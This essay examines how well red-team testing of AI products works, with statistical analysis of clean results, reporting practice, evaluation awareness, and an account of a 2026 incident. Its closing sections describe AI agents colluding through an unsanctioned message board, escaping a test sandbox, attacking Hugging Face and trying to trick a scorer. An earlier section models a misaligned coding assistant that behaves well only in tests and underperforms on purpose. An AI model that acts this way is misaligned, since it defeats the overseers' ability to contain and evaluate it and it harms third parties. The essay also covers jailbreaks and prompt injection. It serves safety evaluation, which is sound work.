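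The faults in these cases meet the conditions to very different degrees:

| Fault | Cheap to trigger repeatedly? | Agreed to be a failure? | Within the usual threat model? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security hole, such as credentials in source code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if testers examine the whole product | Often quick and complete |
| Gap in a filter's configuration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct the configuration |
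| Jailbreak | Usually, though strong safeguards raise the cost | Mostly, given a written policy | Yes | Partial: engineers can block a class of attacks, but others remain |
| Prompt injection against an agent | Yes, especially with automated attacks | Yes | Yes, if the agent reads outside material | Partial: training, filters and limits on what the agent may do |
| Harmful action that nobody requested | In a realistic simulation | Only if the limits of the task are clear | Often not, because there is no attacker | Retraining, monitoring or a delayed release |
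| Sycophancy or emotional dependence | Seldom, since it may build up slowly | Often not | Often not | Retraining, once someone has defined the fault |

Red-team testing thus works best on faults that a security engineer would recognise. It can also work well on faults specific to AI, provided someone has written down what the model must not do.

### People, programs and specialists

Human testers can reconsider what they find. CAISI's team dismissed two vulnerabilities, then returned to them and found a use for them, which a program working through a fixed list of attacks would not have done. People also bring languages and local knowledge. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is still limited to English, and the weakness in Llama shows why this matters. A Singapore government agency and Humane Intelligence addressed the problem in late 2024 with an exercise on bias across nine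 countries and languages.

Competitions bring in still more testers. NIST values them because they show what dedicated adversaries can find, particularly against models that already resist known attacks. Public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults, bring Anthropic many varied reports. Expert teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

Automated attackers can run many tests and repeat old ones, work that people would find tedious and do less consistently. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers and repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure that old weaknesses had not returned (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI also trains its models against automated attackers, so a model may learn to resist only those attackers. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of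 jailbreak tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

The result still depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in OpenAI's own automated test of prompt injections hidden in outside material. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. It estimated that at least one attempt would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for single attempts and the second is for up to 15, but a company that published only the first would make its model look much more secure.

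The line between human and automated red-teaming is becoming less clear. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find its own flaws. Government testers working with Anthropic built a system that refined a weak jailbreak step by step until it was universal. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In these cases, people chose the target and designed the method, and the program searched for flaws.

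Red teams also need specialists in fields such as biology, because a good jailbreaker can get a model to write three pages about a pathogen but may have no idea whether the instructions would work. VentureBeat reports that 16 biology submissions in the tests of ChatGPT Agent exceeded the danger thresholds, a judgement that takes expert knowledge. Specialists also know what a harmless question looks like, which helps developers avoid blocking students and researchers. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier for nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company already runs the classifier on real Claude conversations and that early data look good.

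### Faults found and harm prevented

The studies measure the number of faults, the number of successful attacks, or the effort an attack takes. None measures how much harm was prevented, which is presumably what the public cares about most.

Suppose testers find two faults in an email assistant, and engineers repair both before launch. Criminals would have discovered the first within a week and used it to steal mail from thousands of people. The second was so obscure that nobody would ever have come across it. The red team's report lists both faults as found and repaired, so readers can't tell which repair prevented harm.

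Government testers' privileged access helps them find faults, but it also makes it harder to judge how many attacks their work prevents. OpenAI acknowledges that malicious users would have found some of the failures AISI discovered much harder to uncover. Fixing them may still have been worthwhile, since attackers improve and secrets leak, but counting each fix as a prevented attack would exaggerate the benefit. The chain of vulnerabilities CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent is a stronger case because the product was in use, the attack worked half the time, and a successful attacker could have taken over the user's accounts. Still, no one knows whether a criminal would have thought of the same combination.

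AISI's comparison of expert effort comes closer to measuring harm than a count of jailbreaks does. If an attack takes 40 times as much work, some attackers will give up, though a well-funded group may not. To estimate how much harm testing prevents, researchers would need records, most of them held by developers, of how many people tried to misuse a product and how many succeeded, before and after a repair.

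## How much does passing the test show?

Suppose engineers fix the email assistant's fourteen faults, and the testers attack it again and find nothing, so it passes. How much the company can conclude depends on how many attempts the testers made, how they chose them, and how many earlier versions failed. The four calculations below use invented numbers, and each relies on an assumption that rarely holds for red-team tests.

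### No failures in 3,000 attempts

In the simplest case, testers make n attempts, each attempt has the same chance p of making the product fail, and no attempt affects another. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A clean result is very unlikely if p is high, so it is evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians use the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. After n clean attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three.

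For 3,000 clean attempts, the bound is 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses of the assistant would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that.

The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by expected use in the same way, using 9,000 responses from each model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. The gap between the two models' failure rates therefore depends on whether a company counts gibberish as a failure.

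Many tests are smaller than 3,000 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A clean result on all 520 puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 attempts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get a clean result on this test 59% of the time.

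Researchers face the same problem when they compare two versions of a model. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 trials per model typically produced no failures. This showed that failures were rare in both the original model and the retrained one, but not whether retraining had made them rarer. The researchers then measured the failure under conditions that made it common and extrapolated back to normal conditions. This took 4,096 trials, about 87 times fewer than measuring the rare rates directly.

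*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test to forecast risk in a large deployment. It measures how fast the risk grows between the worst 1% and the worst 0.1% of 1,000 queries, then projects that trend to the worst query in 100,000. The forecast assumes that the trend continues beyond the measured range, and it can be sensitive to the choice of test queries.

The rule of three requires attempts that are independent and representative of real use, and red-team attempts are neither. Testers choose each attempt based on what happened in the last one. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts this way has run only one trial. Automated attacks are also less independent than they look, because programs often produce them as variations on a few templates. If the 3,000 attempts came from 120 templates with 25 variations each, even a correlation of 0.1 between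 attempts from the same template would make them equivalent to only about 880 independent ones. The upper bound would rise from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

The attempts also differ from what users do. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had a similarity score of 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. This does not show how closely the benchmark prompts resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. Because the test attempts differ from real use, the 0.1% bound does not apply directly to 10 million uses. The assistant may fail less often with ordinary users than with testers who are trying to break it, or it may fail in situations that no tester thought of.

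### An attacker who can try again

Even if an attack works on only 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who keeps trying is likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 3,000 attempts, that chance rises to 95%. A program can easily make that many attempts unless something stops it.

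To estimate the risk of accidents, the company needs to know how often the product fails per use. For deliberate attacks, it also needs to know how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If the company bans an account after 20 suspicious attempts, an attacker with one account has only about a 2% chance of success. An attacker who opens fifty accounts gets 1,000 attempts, which raises the chance to 63%.

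The assumption that every attempt has the same independent chance of success fails here. Suppose two products each fail in 0.1% of attempts. In the first, any wording of the attack works about once in a thousand tries. In the second, one wording in a thousand works every time. The first success may take an attacker about as long with either product, but with the second, the attacker can repeat it at will and post it online for others. An average failure rate doesn't show this difference, so testers should rerun any attack that works and report how often it works again.

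Real attackers also learn from refusals, so they may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts. But if the product responds to the same input in nearly the same way each time, an attacker who keeps resending one message may never succeed.

### Two teams and the faults that remain

To estimate how many faults remain undiscovered, the company might hire two red teams to work separately, then compare their findings. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with 5 faults on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the faults the first team found. If its 15 faults are also a quarter of all the faults in the product, the total is 60. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The teams have found 30 different faults between them (20 + 15 − 5), which leaves an estimated 30 undiscovered.

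Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) gives the example of a biologist who catches some frogs, marks and releases them, and then takes a second catch. Geer recommends a slightly corrected formula, which would reduce the estimate here from 60 to 55.

The calculation assumes that a fault found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. But red teams often read the same papers and start with the same well-known jailbreaks, so they tend to find the same faults, which makes the estimate too low. If working in similar ways led the two teams to have 10 faults in common instead of 5, the estimate would be 30 faults in total, with 25 already found and 5 remaining, and the product would look much safer.

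Teams that share methods can also miss a whole category of faults. Suppose the assistant has 60 faults that a short attack can expose, and another 100 that appear only after weeks of conversation. Two teams that use only short attacks could find 20 and 15 faults, with 5 in common, and the estimate would still be 60, although the true total is 160.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the number of cases of a disease from two sets of records. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the doctors who code a diagnosis in hospital records often also report it to the other registers. The records therefore overlap more than independent records would, and the estimates come out low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because researchers need an extra one to check whether the others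 are independent.

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues checked such estimates against documents with known defects. Software professionals at a NASA centre inspected specifications, including a 17-page cash machine specification with 29 defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the methods was accurate enough. The result suggests that a company should not put much trust in an estimate from two red teams, although inspecting a document differs from attacking a chatbot. Geer proposes three or more independent penetration tests of the same product. For an AI system, it would help to choose teams that use different methods, such as one that writes jailbreaks by hand, one that uses automated attacks, and one that imitates confused users.

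A company with only one team can estimate how many faults remain from how quickly new findings decline. Suppose the testers find 20 faults in the first week, engineers repair them, and the same amount of work finds 15 more in the second week. If each week's work catches the same fraction of the faults present, the product started with 80 faults, and 45 are still undiscovered. A quarter of 80 is 20, and a quarter of the remaining 60 is 15. This estimate also tends to be low, because testers find the easy faults first.

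All these estimates depend on what counts as one fault. If two teams use different attacks that exploit the same weakness, their findings overlap only if the company counts weaknesses rather than attacks. A deeper objection comes from *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023), which argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities in modern software is practically unlimited. The argument draws on results in computing theory such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can settle every question about what programs will do. If Spring is right, an estimate of 60 may reflect what the two teams were able to find more than how many faults the product has.

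Instead of counting the remaining faults, testers can estimate how likely the next test is to find a new one. *STADS* (2018) does this for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many altered inputs. The estimate is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 10,000 automated attacks on the assistant exposed 12 kinds of behaviour only once each, the next attack would have about a 0.12% chance of exposing a new kind. An estimate this low gives a developer a sensible reason to stop testing, but it covers only behaviours that the attack program could have found.

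### Retesting until the product passes

Suppose a bad version of the assistant has a 20% chance of passing each test because the testers sometimes miss its serious faults. Each time it fails, the company makes no useful change and tests it again. If the tests are independent, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, so the bad version has about a 67% chance of passing within five tries.

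Allowing retests also makes a pass weaker evidence that a version is good. Suppose a good version would pass each test 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. If the company allows only one test, a good version is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a bad one. If it allows up to five, a good version is almost certain to pass eventually, but it is only about 1.5 times as likely to do so as a bad one. Someone who initially thought the version was equally likely to be good or bad should be about 82% confident that it is good after a pass on the only permitted test. Under the five-try rule, they should be only about 60% confident after a pass if they don't know how many tries it took.

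In practice the tests are not independent, and the product changes between them. If the same people repeat the same attacks on an unchanged product, they will probably find the same faults, so the chance of a bad version getting through is lower than 67%. If engineers block only the attacks the testers used last time, the chance may be higher.

A company still has to retest after a repair, but it should use new attacks as well as the old ones and count every earlier failure when it judges the final pass. It could also require a version to pass tests by two separate teams. With the numbers above, a bad version would pass both tests 4% of the time and a good version 81% of the time, if the tests really were independent.

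### The "badness-ometer"

Software security experts argued about the value of a clean test long before chatbots. Gary McGraw, then chief technology officer of the software company Cigital, called security tests a "badness-ometer", with a scale running from "deep trouble" to "who knows". A failure shows developers that they have serious work to do, but a pass shows only that the product passed those tests. *Beyond the Badness-ometer* (McGraw, 2006) also asks whether knowing two of five ways to break into a system is good or bad.

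McGraw mainly criticized automated tools that run a fixed set of attacks on a finished product. In the book excerpt posted as Princeton CITP's *Software Security*, he objected that they examine a program only from the outside, whereas real attackers take it apart to learn how it works. Such tests can't detect many design faults. His criticism applies well to a language model that passes a test based on a public list of jailbreaks, particularly if its developer trained it on that list.

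The security consultant Nash (2006), in *ddj*, a mailing-list discussion of McGraw's article, replied that skilled human testers keep up with new attacks, so their tests resemble the attacks a product will face. They also have a strong motive to find something, since they don't want to hand a customer a blank report. Nash also pointed out that a business often needs only a limited claim, such as that an application is not open to known automated attacks, and a penetration test can support that.

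McGraw replied in *ddj* (2006) the same day. He agreed with most of this and thought penetration testing was valuable, though a bad place to start. But he repeated that it can show only how bad a product's security is, never how good.

McGraw is right that no test can show a product to be secure against everything. But if a strong team would probably have broken a bad product, its failure to break this one is evidence that this one isn't bad. In Kaur's example, which uses invented rates, a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, so even odds become a 10% chance. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a system's failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%.

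The campaign has to distinguish unsafe systems from acceptable ones. If it also broke 85% of acceptable systems, failing to break a system would reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so it cannot separate strong safeguards from weak ones by reporting whether it got through. Its comparison of how much effort each model took to break is more useful.

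Even a fixed list can provide good evidence about common faults. Suppose the company wants to know whether its assistant fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, a clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, provided the prompts are independent. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. McGraw's "who knows" is therefore a fair description of a clean result for rare failures, but too pessimistic for common ones. The failures that could cause the most damage are often rare, so his warning still applies to many release decisions.

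The reply to McGraw also depends on knowing how good the testers are. One way to measure this is to plant faults in a copy of the product and count how many the testers find. If they find seven of ten, their chance of catching a given fault of that kind, or catch rate, is around 70%. Briand and colleagues describe an early version of this method in software testing, along with the objection that planted faults tend to be easier to find than natural ones. For AI, Kaur similarly suggests trying the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The result will overstate how well the test works if the model under review behaves differently when it detects a test.

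### What a report must state

To interpret a pass, a reader needs to know the testers' effort, access and skill, the rule for stopping, and the number of retests. This is in addition to the product version and the threat model, which the company should have settled before the test. A useful report on the email assistant might contain these invented entries:

| Item | Entry in the report | What it tells the reader |
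|---|---|---|
| Effort | Four testers for ten working days, plus 3,000 automated attempts from 120 templates | How the testers' resources compare with an attacker's, and how far to trust the 3,000 |
| Access | The assistant's instructions and the mail filter's scores, but no source code | Which faults the testers had a fair chance of finding |
| Skill | Two testers had broken similar products; the team found seven of ten planted faults | How surprising it is that they found nothing |
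| Stopping rule | Stop after ten days, whatever the results | Whether anyone could end the test when the results looked good |
| Retests | Third version tested; the first two failed | How many chances the product had to pass by luck |

The report should give the testing effort in hours as well as attempts, and explain how the developer counted them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), about Anthropic's defences against universal jailbreaks, does this fairly well. The researchers estimated the total hours from records of when participants were active and calibrated the estimate against a survey, though they warn that participants may have overstated their hours in it. The paper also states that participants learned which of their answers had met the threshold for success and could resubmit each report once. This limit on resubmissions does not show how many versions of the defence Anthropic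 tested.

Time limits affect which faults testers look for. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it was easy to exploit, leaving harder areas largely unexplored. Access also affects what testers can examine. SANS, a security-training organisation, points out that hired testers often have only a few weeks, which may not be enough to learn how a product works. It recommends explaining the design to them and, if they cannot get past an outer layer of protection, switching that layer off so they can test what lies behind it.

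A report should also list what the testers left out. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, asks testers in its guide *AI security testing* to decide beforehand which parts of a system they will cover and how thoroughly, and to report untested threats as findings. OpenAI did some of this in its system card for GPT-6 Astra by disclosing that AISI had run out of time to finish testing the model as an agent.

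Published reports often omit basic numbers. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly by companies, and found no common standard for disclosure. Only three led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour, though one of those released a full set of 38,961 attacks. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both the harmful cases and the cases tested.

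As Kaur describes it, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of the 328 prompts tested produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

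Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, including the number of independent trials, the number of failures and how often the test succeeds against a model known to be dangerous. The template has no field for the number of earlier versions that failed, so a developer whose fifth version passed could fill in every field without mentioning the first four.

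## What does testing before release miss?

The email assistant could still do harm even if it passed on its first attempt and the testers were skilled, had plenty of time and left nothing out of their report. The testers examined only one version, in the situations they thought of, and the company used the result only to decide whether to release it. Better testing would close some of the remaining gaps, but others require safeguards that continue after the release or begin long before it.

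### From a model to a system

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, by researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, describes one of these gaps. It distinguishes a model (the trained network) from a product (an application built on the model) and a system (the product together with its users and surroundings). A university student using an educational app, for example, is part of a system. The paper argues that most safety work stops at the model and overlooks faults that appear only in combination, much as household cleaners can be safe separately but dangerous when mixed.

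When the model behind an email assistant is tested on its own, it has no mail to leak. If testers try a prompt injection on it, the worst result is a strange summary, which they might record as a minor fault. Once engineers connect the model to an inbox and let it send messages, the same weakness can expose a user's private mail. The risk also depends on users, since an approval step protects only people who read what they approve.

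Testing a model alone can also make a product look worse than it is. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate at which a model attacked the infrastructure around a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it covered one kind of misbehaviour.

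Better testing can close much of this gap. The Scale researchers want testers to test the finished product, with its real tools, against a safety specification written for its use. A reply that would be dangerous from a medical adviser may be acceptable in a writing tool, so the model's developer can't write a single specification that suits every company building on the model. They also want testers to attack the monitoring, much as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests.

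Even a test of the whole product has to simulate the conditions of real use, and the simulation leaves things out. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving some employees access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The new tests should catch those failures next time, but OpenAI first found them through use, so it needed a small, reversible release as well as testing.

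### Harm that builds over a conversation

On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published a paper on weaknesses in safety evaluations. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, the paper argues that testing a model with single prompts and scoring how often it refuses may not show how the model behaves in real use. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user prepares a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. A tester who grades each answer separately may pass them all, because a kind relative could ask any one of the questions and only the whole conversation suggests that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit.

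Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and react to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently every time. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This rule is sensible, but it makes results depend heavily on conversation length. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail 1% of one-answer conversations and about 18% of twenty-answer conversations. A report on such a test therefore has to state how long the conversations were.

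The networking company Cisco tested frontier models with both single-prompt attacks and attacks that ran over several turns. Every model failed against some of the multi-turn attacks, and the lowest failure rate was 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite (Cisco, 2026). Cisco reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, both since superseded, did well against single prompts but much worse in conversation. A business that chose between models by their published single-prompt scores would have missed this weakness.

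*CompanionSafe* (2026) applies this kind of test to AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. One model plays a user with a written personality and pushes the companion towards a particular harm. The companion sees only its character description and the dialogue, so it isn't told what is being tested. A third model then labels the dialogue safe or unsafe and identifies the turns that justify an unsafe label. The researchers generated 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns) to compare risk across lengths. Even seven turns is very short for a product that some people may talk to every evening.

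Tests that count only refusals can miss differences in how much harm models do. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether models would play the seller in an online marketplace scam, in which the buyer pays an advance fee of $35 or $70. Eight of the ten models did so when asked. Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus and OpenAI's GPT looked about equally bad when judged by refusals, since none of them refused often. They looked better when the researchers checked whether the buyer had actually been harmed. Another model, Muse, warned the buyer directly, which was the most useful safety behaviour in the study. The researchers suggest scoring what happens to the other person's money as well as counting refusals.

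Developers can close most of this gap with longer simulated conversations and better measures of harm. They can't simulate every conversation that lasts months, so they also need monitoring that considers a user's history as well as the latest message. Scale's researchers recommend such monitoring as part of system-level safety, though it requires a company to keep and analyse more of what its users write.

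### Ordinary and vulnerable users

A red-teamer who asks about methods of self-harm and receives a refusal will usually record that the safeguard worked, but the same refusal may fail a person with suicidal thoughts. Anthropic's November paper uses this example, Business Standard reports. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals, even though someone in distress may need an empathetic reply and guidance towards human support. The paper recommends testing for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and asking psychologists and other specialists to define a good response.

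Developers already do some of this. Anthropic's system card from February 2026 has separate sections for tests on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and eating disorders. It also covers harmless requests and requests whose context is ambiguous. A company that ran only adversarial tests would have little reason to look at most of these.

Automated grading makes such faults easier to miss. Developers often use a language model as a judge because it can read far more conversations than people can. Anthropic warns that these judges may overlook harmful information, or give higher scores to long answers and to models from their own developer. A judge may also mark a harmful answer safe because it contains a warning.

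Some languages have hardly any working tests. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, tried using language models to judge whether other models had refused properly. In an initial experiment with 50 prompts per language for each model, up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts in the native language failed or were blocked, presumably because the text triggered the judges' own safeguards. At that rate, a developer that dropped the missing judgments would be reporting on a minority of the dangerous cases, which may well be the milder ones.

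Human judges who speak the languages, and specialists who know the users, can close much of this gap before release. Harm that develops in a person's life is harder to test for. A simulated user can show how an AI companion replies to someone who feels lonely, but not whether a real person sees less of their friends after six months of using it. Many of the people who tried OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o even liked it. To find and fix such harms, developers need to follow up with consenting users over time, give people an easy way to complain, and be willing to change a product that users seem to like.

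### Changes after sign-off

A company can change a product's safety without changing the model. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, the share of multi-turn attacks that succeeded fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, with the same model and test prompts. If a product passed testing with reasoning on and the company later switched it off to save money, such attacks would succeed about twice as often, but the old test report would still name the right model.

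Updates can also add behaviour that testers could not have observed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) gives the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later software update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, so even retesting the printer on the day of the update would have found nothing wrong.

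A developer can handle its own changes by retesting, provided it decides beforehand which changes require a new test. These should include changes by suppliers, since a company that rents its model may not control when the model changes.

Attackers also change their methods. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay on how companies turn test results into public statements, cites a Google DeepMind report on prompt injection as showing that tests with fixed attacks can create false confidence. Testers can do better by adapting their attacks to the product's defences, but they can only try attacks they can think of at the time. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem, and that organisations need continued monitoring and a way to respond. Scale's researchers say the response has to be fast enough to fix a newly found weakness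 before attackers exploit it widely.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A test is informative only if the product behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch temporarily to a cleaner mode. Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may then behave differently even if no one planned it.

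Kovařík and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to work out what a company can conclude from testing such a model. They assume only that the model behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it has desires or consciousness.

In their example, a company has built an AI coding assistant. If the assistant is aligned, it tries to write secure code. If it is misaligned, it would prefer to put security holes in the code it writes after release. Before testing, the company considers the two equally likely. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it detects no deliberate security hole. Customers will then use the assistant 10,000 times.

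In the simplest analysis, the misaligned assistant inserts a hole at a fixed rate, such as 1% of the time, in both tests and real use. It would then pass all 1,000 tests with a probability of 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%. If the odds that the assistant is misaligned were even before testing, a pass would lower them to less than 1 in 20,000. This calculation is the same kind that underlies the rule of three, and it would justify a lot of confidence.

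Now suppose the assistant always knows whether it is in a test. A misaligned assistant can write secure code in every test and insecure code afterwards, so it passes just as reliably as an aligned one. The company learns nothing about the assistant's intentions from a pass, and the odds that it is misaligned stay even however many tests the company runs. The tests can still show that the assistant can write secure code. But a poor score on a dangerous skill would not show that the assistant lacks the skill, because it might have underperformed on purpose.

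At the other extreme, the tests are so realistic that the assistant can't distinguish them from use. It then has to insert holes at the same rate p in both, so a higher rate means more sabotage after release but a lower chance of being released. Suppose it gains nothing from writing secure code or from being held back. Its expected gain is then proportional to (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup> × p, the chance of passing multiplied by the rate of sabotage afterwards. This is greatest when p is 1/1,001. At that rate, it has about a 37% chance of passing, and if released it inserts about ten holes in 10,000 uses.

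A pass is therefore much weaker evidence than in the simplest analysis. It lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%, because an aligned assistant always passes and a misaligned one passes 37% of the time. But the tests do limit the damage, since an assistant that might have sabotaged all 10,000 uses now sabotages about ten. These numbers depend heavily on what the assistant gains from each outcome. If secure code were worth even 1% as much to it as a security hole, then by the same calculation it would do best never to insert a hole.

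Real tests probably fall between the two extremes. If real use sometimes contains unmistakable signs that it is real, a misaligned assistant may behave perfectly in every test and cause harm only when it sees those signs. More tests of the same kind would then not improve the chance of catching it. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that evaluators have to recognise the harm. A deliberate security hole that looks like an honest mistake, or that nobody notices, would not stop the release.

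Kovařík and colleagues conclude that developers should design tests to withstand strategic behaviour unless they have compelling evidence that a model isn't capable of it. They describe their calculations as illustrations, and warn against inferring that a company could make the risk as small as it likes by running enough tests. Some critics expect that developers will always be able to make tests realistic, or will detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues reply that both hopes depend on methods nobody has yet tried on future models.

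Studies of current models disagree on whether evaluation awareness makes models look safer or less safe than they are. In nine conversations in the marketplace study, Opus reasoned that a placeholder address suggested a simulation. The models that suspected a test mostly did not go along with the scam, so the results may make models look slightly safer than they are.

In a study described in *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The company found this somewhat surprising, because one would expect models to behave better when observed. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even where they gave the wrong rate of respecting warnings in production.

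Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it simulated the incident in which Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. In every case, the model acted only after stating that its environment was simulated. Because the model was right, Anthropic is cautious about predicting what the models would do in a real environment.

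More realistic tests can narrow this gap, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a new version of a tool for automated multi-turn tests, added features for this purpose. Developers have to keep updating their tests for each new generation of models because, as OpenAI notes, a setting that seemed realistic to one model may look obviously artificial to the next. They also need to compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use, which they can only do by monitoring the model once people are using it.

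### The Hugging Face incident

A release gate can't prevent harm that a model does before anyone decides whether to release it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, happened while OpenAI was still testing the models responsible.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can discover and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company uses the results to choose safeguards for a release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, as in its other capability evaluations, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the models. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no release gate would have applied to it.

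Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service. By May 26 they had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity disabled the service, and OpenAI took it offline and repaired it. The leaders handling the response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7.

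Agents regained access to the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Over the whole intrusion, they ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. It disclosed the attack publicly on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the attack the next day. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

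METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board and 700 joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. These agents already knew how to get the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating.

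The design of the test probably contributed. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible or broken. A test that gives credit for stopping or asking for help would be safer to run, but it would not restrain a model that kept trying anyway.

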